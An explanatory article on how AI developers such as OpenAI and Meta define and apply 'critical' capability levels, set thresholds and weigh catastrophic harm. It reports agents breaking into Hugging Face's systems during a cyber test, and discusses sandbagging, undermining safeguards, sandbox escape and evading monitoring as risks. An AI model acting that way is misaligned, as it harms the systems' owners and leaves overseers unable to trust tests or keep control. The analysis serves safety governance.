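# Critical-risk AI systems: what the designation means for developing and deploying a model

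## What a critical-risk designation is

A critical-risk designation is an AI developer's finding that one of its models belongs to the highest risk level in the developer's own safety framework. Such findings concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made its first such finding on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level OpenAI calls Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

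The developer, not a government or other outside body, defines the critical-risk level and decides whether a model has reached it. Developers attach different meanings and duties to the word "critical", so a critical model at one company may not resemble one at another.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger particular safeguards once a model has them. The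 frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it.

Each part of a framework builds on the one before it, as in the biological category of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first part is a feared harm, here an attack with a biological weapon that kills or gravely injures thousands of people. The second is a threat model, which describes step by step how a capability could lead to that harm, and through whom. In one of OpenAI's threat models, a would-be attacker with only basic technical training could not make a known pathogen alone but might manage it with a model's help. OpenAI therefore sets a capability threshold at meaningful help to such a novice, beyond what the tools of 2021 already gave.

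A threshold is a description in words, so the developer needs tests that show whether a model fits it. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from forming the idea of a weapon to releasing it, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Before running the automated tests, OpenAI sets a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. If the model reaches that score, experts can examine it more closely.

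If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI has to add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict it to vetted users. It also has to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides.

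An error early in the chain carries through to the end. If the threat model omits a route to harm, nobody writes a test for it or builds a safeguard against it. If testers prompt a model badly, it can appear to fall short of a threshold it has in fact crossed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Capability, risk and harm

People use "critical" to describe what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm with safeguards in place, or how severe that harm would be. For example, a model that can break into a power grid's control systems has that ability whether it runs on an isolated computer or is available to anyone with an account, but a blackout is far more likely in the second case. The damage from a blackout would depend mostly on the grid and the people who rely on it.

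Since April 2025, OpenAI has used "Critical" to describe a model's capability, so it could designate Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judge its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI no longer grades residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, in levels. It asks only whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because, although OpenAI lists ways to measure safeguards, such as the effort hired attackers need to get past a model's refusals, it decides case by case what standard they must meet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework how small the remaining risk has to be.

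OpenAI uses the same definition of severe harm for Critical and for High, the level below it, so Critical doesn't simply mean a larger disaster. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Scale is still sometimes a factor, as in biology, where OpenAI justifies the Critical level partly by the prospect of millions of deaths.

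OpenAI used "critical" differently in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risk and gave each model two scores, one before safeguards and one after. A model could be "critical" before safeguards and "high" after them. Staff got the second score by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI dropped that method in 2025 and called it flawed. One weakness is that a model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test even if a skilled user could talk it out of refusing. OpenAI now aims to measure how well each safeguard works.

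Other developers use the word in still other ways. The table is based on the passages METR quoted from their frameworks in December 2025 and includes OpenAI's current usage for comparison.

| Developer | Term | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical capability | The upper of two capability levels |
| Meta | Critical risk threshold | The top level, based on how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario |
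| Microsoft | Critical risk level | The highest of four grades for a tested capability |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Any capability that, without safeguards, may bring a heightened risk of severe harm |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Any capability, in the areas Amazon tracks, that could cause severe risks to public safety |

At Google DeepMind and Amazon, "critical" marks the point where extra safeguards become necessary, not the highest level of risk. DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, which seems closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. News that a DeepMind model had reached a "critical capability level" would therefore be less serious than the same news about an OpenAI model. The terms are also still changing. In an April 2026 update to an earlier announcement,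 Google DeepMind (2025) introduced another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

### Training, internal deployment and external deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages that a model passes through on its way to the public. In the first, which OpenAI calls research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes the model available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

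The safeguards change as a model moves from training into use. During training the developer knows least about how the model will behave, so OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model that works as an employee's assistant needs wider access to be useful. As access widens, safety depends more on alignment (getting the model to behave as its developer intends) and on controls built into the surrounding system.

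Each version of a model goes through the stages in order, but a company is usually working on several versions at once. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing Astra for release and had large training runs for its successors on hold. A designation can therefore affect a finished model and the training of the next one at the same time.

OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in when the duties begin. For a model with High capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. It also requires security controls during development and, if the High capability is in cyber, safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims or taking actions its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development, even for a model it never plans to release.

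A model can cause harm in several ways that don't involve customers. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and an employee can misuse it. The model can also do damage through its own actions, because much of modern training consists of letting it act. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, the model often runs code and operates software tools, as it does in many tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. No malicious user was involved, and a rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered the incident.

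The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and the training runs it thought most dangerous, and had left some training and other use of models with tools unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, admits this and adds that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

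### How the designation came about

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. OpenAI described its estimates of the levels as speculative, but it attached definite rules to them. It could deploy a model only if the model's score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. If a model remained critical after safeguards, OpenAI could only work on making it safer.

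Five months later, governments got much of the industry to agree to a similar idea. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

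The promise is strong, but it is voluntary and leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model runs. The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after mitigation, so a company that trusts its safeguards can continue with a very capable model. Not every signatory wrote the promise into its own policy. METR compared the twelve published policies in December 2025 and found conditions for halting development in eight. The other four belonged to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed in Seoul.

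Meta's framework of February 2025 came close to the Seoul wording. In a passage METR reproduces, Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model has reached the critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated". A model with a catastrophic ability that Meta believed it could contain would therefore not trigger the stop.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and kept only the High and Critical levels. It removed "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how the company ran the process. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for High systems, and during development as well for Critical ones. The revision also gave far more space to misalignment. The 2023 text had called, in a single sentence, for dependable evidence that a critical model would not begin critical-level tasks on its own initiative.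 The new text listed safeguards against a misaligned model and applied some of them to internal use. AI Lab Watch welcomed this change but called the safeguards themselves inadequate. The revision also replaced the fixed ceilings on residual risk with a judgement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

At that time OpenAI had no model at the Critical level, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Eleven days later it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, which it would revise. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, using the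 threshold it had written in April 2025.

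## What counts as massive, irreversible harm

OpenAI's Critical level depends on its definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California and New York chose much lower figures in their legal definitions of "catastrophic risk", and OpenAI uses a similar figure in a second framework. Irreversibility is harder to quantify. People use the word for a death, for a computer file that nobody can take back, and for a mistake that nobody has the power to correct anymore.

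### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI says it sets a high bar because it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and because it deals with many lesser harms by other means. The dollar figure dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* combined it with a vaguer human toll, the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and counted existential risk in the same category. In 2025 OpenAI replaced "many" with "thousands". The figures could change again in the framework revision that Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

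Lawmakers set a far lower threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. New York adopted the same figures when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

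OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the document follows the legal figures closely. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently, because it sets out the company's own approach and can go beyond what the law requires.

| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Purpose |
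|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not required | Choosing which capabilities need thresholds and special safeguards |
| Systemic risk, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes | Meeting legal requirements |
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes | Marking the risks that developers must explain and report |
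| Catastrophic risk, New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss, not counting falls in share value | Yes | Same as California's |

OpenAI's financial figure is at least 200 times the legal one. The gap in deaths is somewhat smaller, since 2,000 deaths would be 40 times the legal figure and 5,000 would be 100 times. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). That is well under $1 billion and more than a thousand times smaller than OpenAI's figure, though the attack had many other victims.

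The gap makes more sense given what each definition requires of developers. When a model gains a capability that could lead to severe harm, OpenAI may have to build expensive safeguards or stop developing the model. The laws mostly require developers to explain and report. Under an earlier version of California's bill, developers had to say whether and how they managed catastrophic risks but did not have to meet a set safety standard, according to the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis. Explaining a risk costs a company little, so lawmakers could apply that duty to a wide range of accidents. Stopping development is so expensive that a company that promised to do it over every possible billion-dollar accident would probably not keep the promise for long.

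The legal figure is also partly a convention. In July 2025 California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and two months later it was 50. New York's original law used 100 or more, according to the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act*. The $1 billion threshold stayed the same throughout. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that he and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center have since used the legal threshold to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because it appears in some of the new AI laws.

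OpenAI's definition sets a higher threshold than the legal one, but some harm could meet it without meeting the legal one, because the laws count only harm from a single incident. Suppose criminals used a model to carry out a thousand separate ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, and each attack cost $300 million. The $300 billion total would reach OpenAI's figure, but no single attack would reach California's. The kind of loss also matters. If a cyberattack stopped a country's card payments for a week, most of the loss would be business that never took place. That is economic damage, but a court might not treat it as damage to property.

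New York's law also requires that the harm come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker closely directed the model at every step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however large the damage. California's list is similar, and its law leaves out risks from information that is already public, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such list.

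OpenAI uses almost the same words for the top cyber tier in its Frontier Governance Framework as for the Critical cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, even though the two frameworks give very different figures for the amount of harm. It seems that the figures help OpenAI decide which kinds of harm to study but have little effect on how capable a model must be before the company acts.

None of the four definitions gives a probability either. The two state laws refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and OpenAI only to a risk that safeguards "sufficiently minimize". US nuclear regulators, by contrast, require operators to show that the chance of reactor failure is below one in ten thousand per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Engineers can estimate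 how often a reactor will fail from how its pumps and valves have performed, but AI developers have no comparable data for a kind of attack that has never happened. Still, without a number, two people can agree that a harm would be severe and disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### What nobody can undo

For AI, it is more useful to define irreversible harm as harm that no feasible later action can undo or repair than to take the word literally. Every loss is literally irreversible because nobody can turn back time, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Under the narrower definition, death is the clearest example, while most financial losses are reversible because people can rebuild a factory or restore a database from a backup.

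A harm can be massive or irreversible without being both. A single death is irreversible but far below any of the figures above. A blackout that cost $300 billion would be massive, but engineers could restore the power. Any patient deaths during the outage would still be irreversible.

An act can also be impossible to undo, whether or not it ever does harm. The main example in AI is publishing a model's weights. Anyone can download them, and some users retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then upload the result. Casper puts the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars at most, and says in the Harvard Gazette interview that a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 such models. If the developer later found that the model was dangerous, it could delete the original but not the copies. The same is true if the weights are stolen.

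A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. AI Lab Watch argues that this makes biological and cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first, and the developer will notice and withdraw the model before anything worse occurs. This argument is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent and victims complain, but it is weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could also be the largest. Cutting off access would not contain a pathogen that had been released or erase instructions that an attacker had already saved.

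Harm can also be irreversible because people lose the power to correct mistakes. OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This may not hurt anyone or damage any property when it happens, but it matters because other mistakes are reversible only while someone can still step in. The loss is temporary if an agent escapes its sandbox and staff shut it down an hour later, and irreversible if people never regain control.

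That case is an example of what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales, who uses Ord's definition, gives as examples human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. The dictatorship example shows that people using AI could also take away everyone else's power to correct mistakes, without any AI system escaping control. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in late 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean this strictly, no commercial or scientific gain could make up for losing that control, and weighing one against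 the other would be a mistake.

### Harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria, which OpenAI describes as reasons to prepare in advance. There must be a plausible route to the harm, the potential harm must be severe, and tests must be able to track the capability behind it. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The fifth criterion, that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", comes close to irreversibility.

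OpenAI counts a harm as instantaneous if people feel it immediately, and as irremediable if it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. Either is enough. An attack on a power grid would qualify because the damage is immediate, even if engineers could repair the grid within days. An engineered virus might take months to kill most of its victims, but it would qualify if no vaccine or treatment could stop it once it was spreading. So a model can be Critical because of a reversible harm, and "massive, irreversible harm" describes the level only roughly.

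OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, fits the test less obviously because faster research doesn't injure anyone directly. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" because a rapid, hard-to-track increase in capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, and could create new dangers faster than the company can find and control them. The worry is losing the ability to correct mistakes rather than an immediate disaster.

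The criterion is sensible because a developer can watch for and respond to a harm that develops slowly and is reversible, but has to act beforehand if the harm is sudden or irreversible. However, the criterion depends on whether feasible remedies exist, not on whether anyone will use them, so people may still fail to reverse a harm that is slow and, in principle, reversible at every stage.

Persuasion is the most disputed case. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category for models that could influence what people believe and do, but the company removed it in 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not meet the criteria, without saying which criteria they failed, and that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions. It would deal with them through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi agreed that society would have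 to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thought this did not excuse OpenAI, whose earlier Critical level had described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. A model that persuasive could change the result of an election within weeks, and the people it had persuaded might not think anything needed correcting.

OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among the risks covered by its Frontier Governance Framework. The company calls its approach exploratory and has not set capability tiers for manipulation, though it has for cyberattacks. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable if the damage builds up slowly enough for monitors to notice.

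Harms can also accumulate even if none is severe enough to count on its own. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which AI causes several kinds of harm at once, the harms make one another worse, and the combination ends in catastrophe. For instance, disinformation could weaken trust in government just as automation put many people out of work, and a distrusted government would find it harder to respond. A polycrisis need not be caused by a single agent or a sudden event. A developer could test its model for each harm separately, find every result acceptable, and still contribute to the catastrophe.

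Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He assumes that AI spreads widely while people and institutions remain in charge, and he deliberately leaves aside the ways AI might reduce the same harms. His argument is therefore a better reason to watch for combined harms than to hold back any particular model. A capability threshold would also work poorly against such harms, because the danger depends on how millions of people use many models, and one developer withholding one model might change very little.

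### The value of keeping an option open

Waiting seems prudent when a release cannot be undone, but it also has drawbacks. Economists worked out in the 1970s when waiting is worthwhile despite them. In their 1974 article *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and people will know more later about the benefits of preserving the land. Waiting lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to build, while building now removes the choice before they learn more. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this choice is a reason against building, even for someone who does not dislike risk.

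Claude Henry reached a closely related result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that people who plan as if the average outcome were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.1 probability that the model is catastrophic and releasing it causes a loss of 150. The table gives the average value of each option.

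| Course | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 20 - 0.1 x 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 x 10 | 9 |
| Release now, withdraw after one period if catastrophic, with the loss held to 30 | 0.9 x 20 + 0.1 x (10 - 30) | 16 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Best not to release, since 10 - 15 = -5 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 5, so a developer that compared it only with never releasing would release. Waiting is worth 9, because the developer gives up one period's earnings but avoids the catastrophe.

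That advantage disappears if the developer can withdraw the model in time, because releasing now is then worth 16. It also disappears if the developer learns nothing by waiting. The developer would then face the same danger with only one period of earnings left, so it would do better not to release at all and would end up with 0, less than the 5 from releasing now. The case for holding back a release that looks worthwhile on average therefore needs both irreversibility and learning. If the danger were greater, holding back would be justified without either. At a probability of 0.2, releasing now would be worth 20 - 30 = -10, so the developer should not release the model even if it could never learn more.

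Real tests reveal some dangers but not all. Suppose they always pass a safe model but sometimes miss a catastrophic one. Each miss means a net loss of 140, which is the loss of 150 less the 10 earned in the remaining period. With the figures above, waiting is better than releasing now only if the tests catch more than about 71 per cent of catastrophic models. A developer can also use the delay to make the model safer, which lowers the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's decision to hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be a delay of this kind, since OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

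The example also shows why the form of release matters. Publishing the weights resembles the case worth 5, while offering the model through the developer's servers may come closer to the case worth 16. The higher value depends on the developer noticing the harm and cutting off access before the loss exceeds 30. The ability to withdraw the model is worth much less if misuse stays hidden or the first incident does most of the damage.

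The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the developer collects most of the earnings while strangers would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. If the developer expected to bear only 30 of the 150, it would value releasing now at 20 - 0.1 x 30 = 17 and waiting still at 9. It would release the model even though waiting was better overall.

Sunstein accepts much of the case for waiting. He recommends that regulators who know too little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. But he objects that delay can cause irreversible losses too. Money spent on a precaution may be impossible to recover, and people may die because the precaution kept them from getting something they needed.

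Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm, and models that find unknown software flaws are a clear case. A hospital's security staff could use such a model to repair flaws before criminals found them. If a patient dies because of an attack during the delay, that death is as irreversible as one from an attack that the model made possible. In the example, if the delay did more than 4 worth of damage, releasing now would again be the better choice. The delay would also achieve less if a rival published the weights of a similar model in the meantime.

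## How developers turn the harm into a capability threshold

Developers cannot test whether a model will cause thousands of deaths, so they work backwards from that harm to an ability that would help someone cause it. They then choose a task they can give the model to test for that ability, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to the company's first framework, lists mass casualties or major financial loss from attacks on zero-days in popular software as one of the outcomes to prevent. Zero-days are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. In the matching threat scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month on average, and does this much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without frontier AI. Meta therefore looks for the ability to find and exploit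 flaws reliably in large bodies of real code.

Meta first tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the model High and gives it harder, more realistic tasks. For zero-days, Meta confirms the High rating if the model produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software.

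The 75 per cent threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model with only a 13 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has about a 75 per cent chance of solving it within ten tries. A low threshold suits a screening test, since a false alarm means some extra work for Meta, while a miss would end the inquiry.

Even the harder tasks leave out much of what it takes to cause the harm. An attacker with a working exploit still has to reach a target that matters and do lasting damage before the defenders respond. Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophic outcome is "often extremely complex" and involves much besides the model. Reaching a threshold means that a model could contribute to the harm, but it is weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

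### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for its Tracked Categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's earlier framework. Meta's current list is nearly identical but has no separate criterion for measurability. Meta counts a risk as plausible only if staff can define a scenario to simulate.

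OpenAI considers a risk plausible if staff can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. The path doesn't have to be likely, so this criterion excludes few risks by itself. The severity criterion is stricter, because the harm has to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

A developer may set no threshold for even a very severe danger if it can't measure the risk. OpenAI needs tests whose results closely track the potential for harm, and it can't always build them. In 2025 it stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI therefore has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear weapons.

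Nuclear and radiological weapons are now one of five Research Categories, areas that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The other four are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Some of these abilities would not hurt anyone directly but would make other dangers harder to control. For example, a model that sandbagged a biology test could appear to fall short of a threshold it had crossed. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

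That is a sensible way to treat immature science, but it means that a danger, however severe, can lack a threshold because nobody knows how to measure it.

A harm is net new if it was out of reach with the tools available in about 2021. Whether it was out of reach depends on the attacker as well as on scale and cost, so a harm that a government laboratory could already cause may still be net new if a small group could now cause it.

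### OpenAI's three Critical thresholds

In biology and chemistry, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel "Class A" agent. OpenAI takes this term from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and uses it for agents that are very deadly and spread easily. A model is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat, even a known, regulated one, from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI fears that the ability to create threats this severe would spread, with millions of deaths and few defences available to society.

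The High threshold, by contrast, covers help to novices with known threats. OpenAI treats help to experts as more serious, even though there are far fewer of them. With that help, experts could make a new disease, which would lack the vaccine or treatment that may exist for a known one. If the model can do all the work itself, a shortage of experts no longer limits anyone, which would explain why a known threat is then enough to meet the Critical threshold.

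OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold also has two alternative conditions. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many real-world critical systems that are hardened (strengthened against attack) and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

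This threshold is based on the risk that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI considers attacks that use new zero-days especially serious because they are unpredictable and scarce, and a Critical model could make them much more common. OpenAI's infrastructure matters because a model that could bypass the company's sandboxes and monitoring might leave it unable to track or limit any other risk.

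In AI self-improvement, a model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, so that each version can help build a better one. OpenAI's leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. Its lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last for several months.

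The harm here is that OpenAI's oversight could fall too far behind to keep people in control of the system. The link between ability and harm is looser than in the other two categories. An exploit for a power station's control system is suited to causing a particular kind of damage, while faster research could lead to a cure, a weapon or a better chatbot.

The lagging indicator also comes very late. If each generation took four weeks, a company that waited three months to confirm the trend would have gone through about three generations. Only the leading indicator could give an early warning, but OpenAI doesn't define in the threshold what makes a research agent superhuman.

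### Meta's outcomes and the other top levels

In 2025 Meta called a model critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Version 2 keeps this condition but also counts a model as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to such a scenario, for instance during training. Meta also added loss of control as a third area of risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It now labels the critical level "Develop with Mitigations", whereas in 2025 it told staff to stop.

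Meta uses the same definition for every kind of danger. It lists the abilities separately, as examples under each scenario, and can revise them without changing the threshold. Meta argues that the outcomes worth preventing will change less than the capabilities of any particular model. That argument is sound, but a stable definition is also general. OpenAI's cyber threshold gives testers a fairly specific ability to look for, while Meta's staff first have to decide which scenarios count and what would be a "substantial" contribution to one.

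Meta uses a different method for loss of control because it thinks many of the eventual harms are hard to foresee. It aims to prevent the controls themselves from failing, which would mean losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in operation. This can happen when research produces new capabilities faster than staff can evaluate them, so Meta places rapid AI research under loss of control, while OpenAI gives it a separate category. Google DeepMind also combined the two subjects when it merged its misalignment and machine-learning research areas in April 2026, according to the independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

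OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, has a separate scale for loss of control. A model in the top tier would outperform the most expert humans at most complex projects, work alone for long periods, and be stealthy enough that monitoring could not reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

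The table compares these levels with those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. DeepMind's current wording comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Microsoft's grade comes from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Top level or thresholds | What brings a model there | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | An ability that opens a new kind of route to severe harm, in one of three tracked areas | Capability |
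| Meta | Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Risk, partly after considering safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | An ability that may bring a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards | Capability |
| Anthropic | CB-1, CB-2 and AI research automation | Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), help with novel ones (CB-2), or the automation of AI research | Capability |
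| Microsoft | Critical | The highest of four grades for a tested capability | Capability |

Anthropic separates known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2), much as OpenAI does with High and Critical in biology. Google DeepMind's levels are harder to match to these. In 2025 the company said it had refined them to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance, and that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a level. The independent review welcomed the lower Tracked Capability Levels that DeepMind added in April 2026, but objected that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

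### One model under different rules

Suppose a model can break into many hardened systems, but its developer has put strong safeguards in place. The model refuses almost every request for help with an attack, monitors stop suspicious activity, and only vetted security researchers can use its full abilities.

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical based on what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra received this designation, and two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

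Under Meta's 2025 definition, the same model would not be critical as long as the safeguards held, because Meta would have mitigated the risk. If attackers found a reliable way around the refusals and Meta could not block it, the model would become critical without gaining any new ability.

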